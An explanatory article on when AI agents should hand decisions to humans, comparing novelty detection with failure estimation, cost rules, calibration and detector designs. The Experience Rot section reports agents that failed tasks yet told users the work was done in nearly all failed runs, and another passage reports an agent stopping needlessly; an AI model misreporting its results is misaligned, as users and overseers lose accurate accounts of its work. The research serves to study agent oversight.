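# Novelty Detection and Competence Estimation as Triggers for Handing Over to a Human

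## The decision to hand over and the signals that can trigger it

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to run code, edit files, send messages or call other software. Many agents can also stop and pass a decision, or control of the whole task, to a human. Researchers call this a handoff, deferral, escalation or, in older work on classifiers, rejection. The trigger for a handoff consists of a score for each case and a threshold, the value at which the score leads to a handoff.

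The score can come from novelty detection, which measures how unlike the agent's training data an input is, or from competence estimation, which measures how likely the agent is to fail. Novelty detection compares the input with the training distribution, the source from which the training data came. If an agent was trained on ten years of scans from one hospital, another scan from that hospital is in-distribution, and a scan from a different kind of machine is out-of-distribution. Novelty and failure often go together, because models tend to do worse on inputs unlike those they learned from, but an agent can also handle a new input correctly or get a familiar one wrong.

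Agents already hand decisions to humans in their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for a stop, at 35 percent, was to let the user choose between possible approaches, and 12 percent of stops were requests for missing passwords or access. Only some of these stops are handoffs in the strict sense. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates deferral from clarification, in which the agent keeps control and only collects information it lacks. A request for a password is not a strict handoff because it doesn't pass a decision to the user, as a choice between approaches does.

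Anthropic adds that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent can also make a mistake that no trigger catches, which is a silent failure, or needlessly hand over a case it would have got right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that silent failures multiply as automation grows, while an agent that always hands over saves nobody any work. A needless handoff takes up a person's time and may interrupt work that was going well.

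### The cost rule

How many needless handoffs are worth accepting to avoid one silent failure depends on what each costs. Let *E* be the cost of a mistake and *H* the cost of a handoff. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on the input at hand, and *q* the probability that the human gets it wrong. If the agent acts, the expected cost is *pE*. If it hands over, the cost is *H* for certain, plus an expected *qE* for the human's mistakes. Handing over is cheaper when

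*pE* > *H* + *qE*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/*E* + *q*.

If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 5 for a handoff, and the human never errs, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of failure exceeds 5 percent. If the human errs one time in ten, the threshold rises to 15 percent.

The rule comes from work on pattern recognition, in particular *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Chow's system could refuse to classify an input, for a fixed penalty, but had no human to hand it to. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the result: the system should refuse whenever its expected loss on the input exceeds the penalty for refusing. Chow treated only the case where all mistakes are equally bad, which gives *p* > *H*/*E*. The result assumes that the system knows the true probabilities.

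Later work on learning to defer, in which a model passes some inputs to an expert (a person or a larger model), took the human's fallibility into account. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule, under which the model hands over when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. Setting the loss of every mistake to *E* gives the formula above, except in exact ties, and removing the expert's loss gives Chow's rule.

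The term *q* is easy to neglect. When handoffs carry no penalty, the optimal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is to hand over if the human is more likely than the agent to be right. An agent that fails on 40 percent of some kind of input should therefore keep those inputs if the human fails on half of them. A human can outperform even a model that makes the best possible use of its input, which *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains by the extra information a human can draw on. A doctor, for instance, may have a test result that the model's input did not include.

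The burden of a handoff and the harm from a mistake both vary in practice. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system with limited expert capacity, where the burden of a handoff depends on the state of the experts' queue. The harm from a mistake depends on the action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible, and a much lower threshold for handing over makes sense for those actions. A timely handoff is also more valuable in tasks with many steps when an early error would be irreversible, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cautions that a threshold suited to single decisions may not be optimal over a whole sequence.

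Sometimes the harm of a mistake and the burden of a handoff can't be measured in the same unit, as when a mistake injures a patient and a handoff takes ten minutes. An operator can then set either a tolerable error rate for the cases the agent keeps or the share of cases it should keep. Franc and colleagues proved that both choices lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss.

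### Signals that stand in for the failure probability

The rule is simple to apply when *p* is known, but the agent doesn't know it. Four kinds of trigger can serve as a substitute. A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an input is, but doesn't estimate whether the agent will fail on it. Selective prediction lets the agent act only when a confidence score, typically the probability a model assigns to its top answer, passes a threshold. A failure predictor is a separate model trained on records of the agent's successes and failures. A competence model is the agent's own estimate of how well it will do at a task, which it can use while planning.

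Research on classifiers with a reject option draws a related distinction between two reasons for refusing an input, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. The information may be insufficient, as when two patients have identical records and only one is ill, or the model may have the wrong form, such as a straight boundary where the true one curves. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar from anything in the training set, which can result from gaps in the data, broken sensors, deliberate attacks or gradual change in the world. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, cite a medical system that withheld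 predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. An input can also be both novel and ambiguous.

These two reasons affect *p* in the cost rule differently. If an input is ambiguous for lack of information, any answer carries a substantial risk of error, so *p* is high. A handoff may not help, because a human who sees only the same record faces the same ambiguity, which makes *q* high too. If an input is new, *p* is uncertain but not necessarily high, because the patterns the model has learned may or may not extend to it.

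A novelty score therefore fits the cost rule only if we also assume that new inputs are the ones on which the model fails. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a common design in which the novelty detector filters inputs before they reach the model and shares no information with it. They count it as an advantage that such a filter works with any model, but this independence is a weakness when the aim is to predict failure. If developers replace a weak model with a much better one trained on the same data, the failure probabilities fall, perhaps to a tenth of what they were, but the novelty scores don't change and the filter hands over the same inputs.

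### An example with 1,000 inputs

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference with numbers. An agent receives 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. It would fail on 27 of the familiar inputs (3 percent) and 20 of the unfamiliar ones. Each mistake carries a penalty of 100, each handoff carries a penalty of 5, and the human never makes mistakes.

| Policy | Handoffs | Failures caught | Silent failures | Needless handoffs | Total cost |
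|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 4,700 |
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 47 | 0 | 953 | 5,000 |
| Perfect novelty trigger | 100 | 20 | 27 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Imperfect failure estimate | 100 | 35 | 12 | 65 | 1,700 |
| Perfect knowledge of failures | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 235 |

The novelty trigger in this example identifies every unfamiliar input and saves money. It is the best policy for someone who knows only the two failure rates, since the 20 percent rate for unfamiliar inputs is above the 5 percent threshold and the 3 percent rate for familiar inputs is below it. But most of the failures occur on familiar inputs, because these are so much more numerous, and no improvement in novelty detection will catch them. Using the failure estimate as the trigger costs about half as much, even though nearly two thirds of its handoffs are needless.

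A worse failure estimate would rank below the novelty trigger. With 100 handoffs on each side, the handoff costs are equal, so the estimate has to catch more than the novelty trigger's 20 failures to win. If an estimate is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and hands over only difficult familiar ones, catching 15 of the 27 familiar failures and none of the unfamiliar ones, the total cost is 3,700. An estimate can also lose by handing over too often. With *n* handoffs it has to catch more than 15 + *n*/20 failures to beat the novelty trigger, so at 640 handoffs it would only tie even if it caught all 47.

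The threshold also depends on the human's error rate. If the human gets 15 percent of the handed-over inputs wrong, the threshold rises to 20 percent, exactly the failure rate on unfamiliar inputs. The novelty trigger then costs 4,700, no better than never handing over, while the failure estimate costs 3,200.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge scores like these by two separate properties. One is how well the score ranks cases, usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Studies of novelty detection use the same measure to compare new and familiar inputs, so their results are easy to mistake for evidence of how well a score predicts failure. In the example, the novelty trigger has an AUROC of 1 for telling new inputs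 from familiar ones, but only about 0.67 for telling failures from successes, compared with 0.84 for the failure estimate when reduced to a yes or a no.

The other property is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the inputs to which a calibrated score gives a 20 percent chance of failure, a fifth fail. A score can rank inputs well without being calibrated. In the example, a score that assigns 3 percent to every familiar input and 20 percent to every unfamiliar one is calibrated, and the cost rule hands over the right group. Dividing all the probabilities by five leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the highest probability is then 4 percent, so no input crosses the threshold and the cost rises back to 4,700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias in an agent's estimates shifts the effective threshold by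 the size of the bias, and that the expected cost grows with the bias.

Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If the agent should act above 80 percent confidence, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96. Franc and colleagues show that a score need only rank inputs by risk, because an operator can tune the threshold on data. That works as long as the tuning data resemble the inputs the agent will meet, an assumption that may not hold for novel inputs. The ranking must also be correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, which gave better results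 on remote-sensing images.

A further problem with language models is that nobody may have set the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions drawn from human records, such as loan approvals and the moderation of Wikipedia comments, and told them how accurate predictions usually are in each situation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand over. They took a model's implicit threshold to be the stated accuracy at which it handed over half the time. This was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Under the cost rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as a handoff, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about eleven times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

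Training can correct this. When told only that a mistake was four times as bad as a handoff, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 64 percent of cases, barely more than the 62 percent without this information. After training on worked examples of how to calculate the better choice, it was right almost every time, including on a dataset it wasn't trained on. But when the researchers removed the statement of accuracy from the prompt, the trained model made up a figure for *p*, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from that. At the four-to-one ratio, its share of correct decisions fell to between 48 and 68 percent.

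## Inputs that are new but handled well, and familiar ones that go wrong

In the example with 1,000 inputs, a trigger that identified every unfamiliar input still missed 27 of the agent's 47 failures and handed over 80 inputs needlessly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) formally described this mismatch in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They studied runtime monitors, which run alongside a neural network and reject inputs that look unsafe. They argued that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it stops, not by how many new inputs it recognises.

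### Training distribution and model scope

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) the true answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

scope(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Two models trained on the same data share a training distribution, but their scopes will usually differ. A robot experiment in *Failing Forward* (2026) illustrates how much scope can change while an input remains unfamiliar. The task was to lift a cylinder that was absent from the training data. A control model that had learned only from successful attempts succeeded in 14.7 percent of 75 trials. The same model succeeded in 53.3 percent after it had also learned from corrected failures, and a modified design reached 62.7 percent.

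A novelty trigger causes a needless handoff on an unfamiliar success, which lies outside the training distribution but inside the model scope. It also misses familiar failures, which lie inside the training distribution but outside the scope, so these become silent failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the two cases "Success OOD" (out-of-distribution) and "Fail ID" (in-distribution). It uses the difference between a score's average values in these two cases to judge whether the score responds to failure or merely to novelty.

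The training distribution also has no sharp boundary, so a researcher has to choose where to draw one. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7 percent of the original test images correctly. When they brightened the images by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4 percent, then to 55.2 percent at a factor of three and 37.9 percent at a factor of four. A cutoff at factor two would reject images that the network classifies correctly about four times in five. Results for individual images can also differ from these averages. The network still recognised one cat at the strongest brightening and misclassified a frog with no brightening.

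The boundary is clearer for entirely new classes, since a dinosaur doesn't belong to any of the ten classes. But it is hard to say whether a badly degraded picture of a dog still counts as a dog. Guérin and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument that even ordinary test images almost always fall outside the region that the training examples span, so only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. An alternative is to call a set of images out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. But novelty then depends on the model and applies to the whole set, so it can't determine whether to hand over a particular input.

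When questions have one correct answer, the model scope, meaning the set of inputs the model gets right, is clearly defined. Researchers can compute it on labelled test data, but a deployed agent doesn't have the correct answers, so it needs a substitute such as a novelty score.

### An imaginary perfect detector

To find out how good a substitute novelty could ever be, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector. They paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar ones, making 27 datasets. Of the nine, three contained classes the network had never learned, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They tested two networks on each dataset. Because they knew which images were new, they could have the simulated detector reject exactly those,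 then count the network's errors among the rejected and accepted images.

Their measures were recall, the share of the network's errors that the detector rejects, and precision, the share of rejected inputs on which the network was wrong. Even for new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests a perfect novelty detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors. Recall was worse for altered images and attacks. Precision was necessarily 1 for new classes, because a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. It was considerably lower for altered images, which the network can still classify correctly.

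The recall figure also depends on how common new inputs are. Suppose a network misclassifies 7 percent of familiar images and every image from a new class. If half of all images come from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches about 93 percent of the errors. If only one image in a hundred comes from a new class, it catches about 13 percent, because most of the errors are now on familiar images. Test sets with a large share of new inputs therefore make novelty detection look safer than it would be in a job where new inputs are rare.

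Real detectors also make mistakes of their own. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of new inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that later work still evaluates error detection and novelty detection separately, even for a method designed to handle both, and proposes evaluating them together.

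This was an early result on small image classifiers, but members of the same group have since found the same pattern in a more realistic task. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It made errors in about 20 percent of 2,212 ordinary test images. Their deliberately simple novelty monitor rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training set. The monitor rejected 19 percent of the images, and the network was wrong on 21 percent of those. The monitor therefore missed about four fifths of the errors, and rejecting images at random would have done almost as well.

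The opposite problem appeared when Dario and colleagues added noise to the images. Under mild noise the network's error rate rose to 32 percent, and the monitor rejected practically every image, including the 68 percent the network had handled correctly. Under the strongest noise the error rate was 82 percent, and the monitor again rejected everything. Under the cost rule, both decisions are right if a handoff costs 5 and a mistake 100, because even a 32 percent error rate then easily justifies handing over the whole batch. If a handoff costs half as much as a mistake, the agent should keep the mildly noisy batch and hand over only the noisiest one, but the monitor rejected both.

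### Why unfamiliar inputs can go well

Models succeed on unfamiliar inputs when the change leaves the correct answer intact and the patterns they have learned still apply. Researchers call a change that preserves the correct answer a covariate shift. For example, a camera might produce grainier pictures of the same animals. A semantic shift introduces classes the model can't name. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that developers work hard to make models robust to covariate shifts. Common image networks are designed to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and developers often train them on altered copies of the same pictures. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications a model should handle such changes instead of flagging them.

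Training a network to detect new inputs better can even make it handle some of them worse. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy on images with covariate shifts by more than 10 percent.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how often a network gave a patient with a finding a higher score than a patient without it. In Hanoi this figure rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for one network and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the other. Part of the rise may come from cleaner labels, since five radiologists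 had agreed on the Hanoi diagnoses, whereas software had extracted the American ones from written reports. But there is no sign that the networks' ability to rank patients collapsed in a new country.

At Stanford, one network still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) well above the others, with a figure over 0.82, but the share of edema cases it reported fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8 percent. The network reports a finding when its score passes a threshold, and the threshold from the first hospital no longer suited the scores at Stanford. For collapsed lung tissue, the second network's share of detected cases rose from 49.5 to 70 percent. A trigger based only on whether the images came from a new hospital would have treated both findings alike.

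### Why familiar inputs can go wrong

A network can fail even on its training data, the only inputs that are indisputably familiar. One of the networks used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

Some of these failures come from ambiguous inputs. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, gives each picture one official label, although many pictures show several objects that have labels. A network that names one of the others is marked wrong. Li and colleagues found that networks were much more uncertain about these pictures than about other pictures of familiar classes. When they used this uncertainty to tell the ambiguous pictures from ones with new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

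Failures on familiar inputs can also be concentrated in a subgroup. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a small group without much effect on its overall result. Sevi and Laulainen (2026) report a possible example from materials research in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*. They tested three models that estimate the energy of crystal structures, which helps chemists choose candidates for calculations that need a lot of computing. Among compounds of manganese, sodium and oxygen, the ranking of candidates was unreliable, although these compounds came from the familiar part of the data. A novelty score ranked them between 19th and 24th most novel of 35 groups, so someone checking the most novel groups first would have reached them late. Sevi and Laulainen don't report how rare the compounds were in training, so rarity is only a plausible cause.

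A third cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason for it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can adopt a shortcut without failing. It fails only if the link between the feature and the answer also weakens or reverses in later cases. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the end learned to run to the end, and often ran past the coin once researchers had moved it. X-ray models often perform worse at other hospitals, and Chapagai and colleagues, citing earlier studies, attribute part of this decline to shortcuts specific to a hospital or its equipment. When a shortcut fails, every part of the input may be familiar and only the combination new.

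Finally, the relation between inputs and correct answers can change, whether or not the inputs do. This is called concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) analyses a contest in which thousands of participants tried to predict the heat stability of enzymes from families outside their training data, mostly with little success. It attributes the poor results to large differences between families in how the measured features relate to stability. If only this relation changes, no novelty detector can help, because a score computed from the input alone stays the same.

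### Agents with out-of-date experience

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied a change of this kind in agents that use tools. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Other changes affected only the meaning of a number, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The services accepted every request in the old form with the usual confirmation, but ignored or misread the outdated part.

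An agent first completed a task on one version and then received a similar task, either on the same version (valid experience) or on the other (out-of-date experience). A comparison group received only the second task. The experiment covered six language models and 12,624 runs, and a program checked whether the stored result matched the request.

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
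|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: the meaning of a number changed | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: the meaning of a number changed | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete: a field or value changed | 100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Incomplete documentation gave the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, without explaining what the number meant. Agents without experience had to guess and were right more often than not. Agents with out-of-date experience used the old meaning in their first attempt every time. When the documentation was complete, a single search would have found the answer, but out-of-date experience still did harm. Agents with out-of-date experience did best, at 49 percent, when the tool description in front of them already listed the new field or value.

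In nearly all of these failures, the agent reported that the task was done. In one run, it wrote a meeting's participants into the old field, the calendar stored the meeting without them, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. The agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. In only 12 of those 438 runs did it tell the user that the change had not taken effect.

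The agents failed because they had stopped checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before acting, but at most 6 percent of agents with experience did, whether that experience was valid or out of date. Agents with valid and out-of-date experience also referred to their earlier task about equally often, so nothing in their reasoning showed that anything was wrong. On a slightly different set of tasks with complete documentation, success fell as experience increased, from 46 percent after one earlier task to 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. A novelty trigger relies on failure becoming less likely as inputs become more familiar, but here it became more likely.

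Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was part of the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent kept it in notes or reusable scripts. A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. An instruction in the request to read the documentation raised it to 99 percent, but success stayed at 25 percent where the documentation lacked the answer. Agents told to read back the stored result and correct it succeeded 91 percent of the time with complete documentation and 69 percent with incomplete documentation, but they made more than twice the usual number of calls to the model.

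The services were small and artificial, each change affected a single detail, and agents with built-in checking steps might do better. The familiarity also came from the agent's own record of earlier work, not from the model's training data. A novelty detector that compared tool descriptions could have detected the renamed field but not the reversed priority scale, because the description was identical in both versions and the first sign of trouble was the stored result.

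### How closely novelty tracks error

Despite these exceptions, evidence suggests that novelty and error tend to go together across whole groups of inputs. In the brightness example, accuracy fell at every step. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compared the size of a shift with the growth in error for models that imitate climate simulations, and found correlations between 0.21 and 0.57, depending on the region, season or physical process. But even at the highest correlation, the size of the shift accounts for only about a third of the variation in error growth.

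A handoff usually concerns a single input, where the link between novelty and error is less dependable. Sevi and Laulainen's novelty score separated familiar crystal structures from new ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.995 to 1.000 across three models, but its correlations with the size of the error were +0.32, +0.16 and −0.10. The score was more useful for groups of compounds. When groups were checked in order of average novelty, the first ten checks found three of the five unreliable combinations of model and group, compared with an average of 1.4 in random order.

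Distance from typical examples can also reveal some errors on ordinary images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image lay from the average example of the class the network predicted. This distance ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.82, well above guessing, but the network's own confidence reached 0.92. Combining distance with two confidence measures scored 0.88, which was worse than using confidence alone. These results come from one network and one training run.

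A model can also be confident and wrong. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tested a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and found that it failed on 12.2 percent of the image pairs in the half where it was more confident. Novelty scores may not reliably catch such errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested image classifiers on 77 kinds of altered or unusual images. A widely used novelty distance separated one network's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but reached only 0.42 for another network. A value below 0.5 means that the second network's errors tended to look more typical of the training data than its correct answers did. Confidence alone reached about 0.85 for both networks.

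Shin and Kim explain that much of what a novelty distance measures is already present in the network's confidence. Their method, CANARY, removes most of this overlap and compares what is left with training examples of the predicted class only, because an image can look ordinary within the whole collection and still be an odd example of the class the network chose. Combining this measure with confidence raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for a network whose confidence was a relatively poor guide, and by less than 0.001 for one whose confidence was already good. The method still misses an image that looks like a typical example of the wrong class, because the network is then confident and the distance is small.

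## Novelty detectors

Developers can build a novelty detector from an agent's training data alone. They need no record of the agent's failures, so the detector can be in place before the agent makes its first mistake. The main designs differ in how they measure an input's difference from the training data.

Most designs compare features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an input before it produces an answer. They use features instead of raw inputs because two photographs of the same cat can differ in every pixel. ResNet-18, a common image network, condenses each picture into 512 features before classifying it.

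### Distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of a class, with an adjustment for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. Let *z* be the input's features, *μ*ₖ the average features of class *k*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

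*M*(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance from *z* to the closest training example as their score, without computing any averages. Some use the distance to the tenth closest, for instance, so that one odd example matters less.

Suppose a network has only two features and one class, with training examples at (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0). The variance is 8 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, and the two don't vary together, so the Mahalanobis formula reduces to *z*₁²/8 + *z*₂²/0.5. Three new inputs then receive these scores:

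| Input | Squared distance from the centre | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (6, 0) | 36 | 4.5 | 2 |
| B, at (0, 3) | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| C, at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A is twice as far from the centre as B, but its Mahalanobis score is only a quarter of B's, because the training examples spread widely in A's direction and hardly at all in B's. The nearest-neighbour score does not distinguish A from B. C gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score although no training example lies there. With a Mahalanobis threshold of 10, the agent would hand over only B. With a threshold of 20 on plain squared distance, it would hand over only A.

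With 512 features instead of two, the covariance matrix has more than 130,000 separate entries, and a developer needs enough data to estimate them. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this step but has to store and search the training examples, and its quality can depend heavily on how many it stores. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested one on an image network trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC for telling ImageNet pictures from those in other collections fell from 0.778 with the whole training set to 0.448, worse than guessing, with 1 percent of it. In spaces with many dimensions, a few training examples also become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points, which can make new inputs appear close to familiar ones.

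### One-class models and random network distillation

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network φ specifically to detect novelty. The network maps each input to a point, and training minimises the average squared distance ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² between the training examples' points and a single centre *c*. The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance from *c*. This resembles the first column of scores in the table, except that training adapts the network's features until familiar inputs lie close together in every direction.

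Developers usually set the centre *c* to the network's average output on the data before this training begins, and then hold it fixed. The network could still reach a perfect training result by ignoring its input and always returning *c*, but every new input would then also score zero. Developers make this harder by restricting the network, for instance by leaving out the constant terms in its layers.

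Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network *g* has fixed random weights, and developers train a predictor network *h* to match its outputs on the training data. The novelty score is the predictor's error, ‖*h*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖². Because the predictor was trained only on familiar inputs, its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. Researchers originally used this score to reward game-playing agents for reaching situations they had not seen before.

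Because the target gives one output for each input, the predictor can learn to match it even where the agent's real task is ambiguous. An X-ray on which doctors disagree gets a low score if similar X-rays were common in training. This is correct for a novelty detector, but the score gives no warning of the ambiguity. The method can also fail to detect novelty if the predictor generalises too well. If the target multiplied its input by three, a predictor could learn the rule from a few examples and match the target perfectly on any input, however new.

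Deep SVDD and random network distillation need only unlabeled examples of familiar inputs. The Mahalanobis formula also needs class labels because it uses an average for each class.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits ℓₖ into probabilities that add up to one, *p*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value counts as a sign of novelty. Selective prediction uses the same number to estimate whether the answer is right.

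The energy score works on the logits directly:

*S*(*x*) = log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

A low energy score indicates novelty in this form, though some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the direction. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the size of the logits and not just on the gaps between them. An input with logits 10 and 5 and another with logits 2 and −3 both have a maximum softmax probability of 99.3 percent, but their energy scores are about 10 and 2. A threshold of 5 would therefore flag the second input, whose features match both classes weakly. Maximum softmax probability and energy both need only a trained classifier and some familiar data for setting the threshold.

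None of these scores is reliably the best. Yang and colleagues compared 17 scoring methods on five combinations of network and training set, each tested against eight collections of unfamiliar images. Energy had an average AUROC of 0.806, the basic Mahalanobis distance 0.745 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.727. A method called ASH, which sets weak features to zero before computing the outputs, scored 0.808 on one network and 0.368 on another.

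Their own method, CORE, splits an input's features into two parts. One part lies along the direction the classifier uses to score the predicted class, and it determines that score. The rest, *r*, has no effect on the score, but members of a class also resemble one another in *r*. CORE therefore measures the angle between *r* and the average *r* for the predicted class, puts the result on a common scale with the energy score, and adds the two. An input can then look suspicious because its outputs are weak or because its *r* points away from the class average. CORE came first in three of the five settings, with an average AUROC of 0.849. The runner-up, an improved version of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.836.

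### Setting the threshold for unknown novelty

Nobody has examples of the new inputs an agent will meet, so developers usually set the threshold with familiar data. For example, a developer scores 1,000 familiar inputs that were not in the training set and sets the threshold so that 950 pass.

This rule fixes the false alarm rate at about 5 percent of familiar inputs, so an agent that receives 10,000 familiar inputs a day will hand over about 500 of them. The rule doesn't control how many new inputs the detector catches. Li and colleagues applied this threshold to 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. Detectors that used scores based on the networks' outputs missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images on average.

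The results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96.3 percent of the time on familiar data. At the same threshold, a detector using the model's output scores accepted more than 95 percent of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and more than 92 percent from another, QNLI. Accepting 95 percent of all examples at random would have worked about as well. For handoff, however, accepting many of the SNLI examples may be the right decision, because SNLI poses the same kind of question about different sentences and the model may still answer correctly.

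A developer might try to prepare for unknown novelty by tuning the threshold on a wide range of strange inputs. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this idea with 24 monitors for image classifiers and nine threats, which included new classes, blurred pictures and adversarial attacks. For each monitor, they chose one threat that it would face later and set the threshold in four ways: using familiar images alone, or adding examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

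They measured success by the geometric mean of recall (the share of errors caught) and specificity (the share of correct predictions the monitor accepts), √(recall × specificity). A monitor that rejects everything scores zero. This guards against a problem with the more common F1 score, which in 116 of 864 experiments led to a threshold that rejected every test image.

Dang and colleagues found that thresholds worked best when tuned on examples of the threat the monitor would face. When that threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone gave a better balance between recall and specificity than tuning on familiar images plus the eight other threats. In one case they examined closely, the added threats were so varied that the scores of both correct and wrong predictions spread out, and the best threshold for the mixture was wrong for the actual threat.

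Dang and colleagues tuned their monitors to reject wrong predictions, so even the version that used only familiar images required labels showing which of those images the network had misclassified. A developer without such labels has to use something like the 95 percent rule. In the same experiments, that rule accepted more correct predictions than the tuned thresholds but missed more errors, and it did worse on the combined measure.

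### Unusual features and uncertain labels

If a detector gives familiar and new inputs the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic weakness of detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Feature distances measure whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, and output scores measure whether the network is uncertain which of its labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

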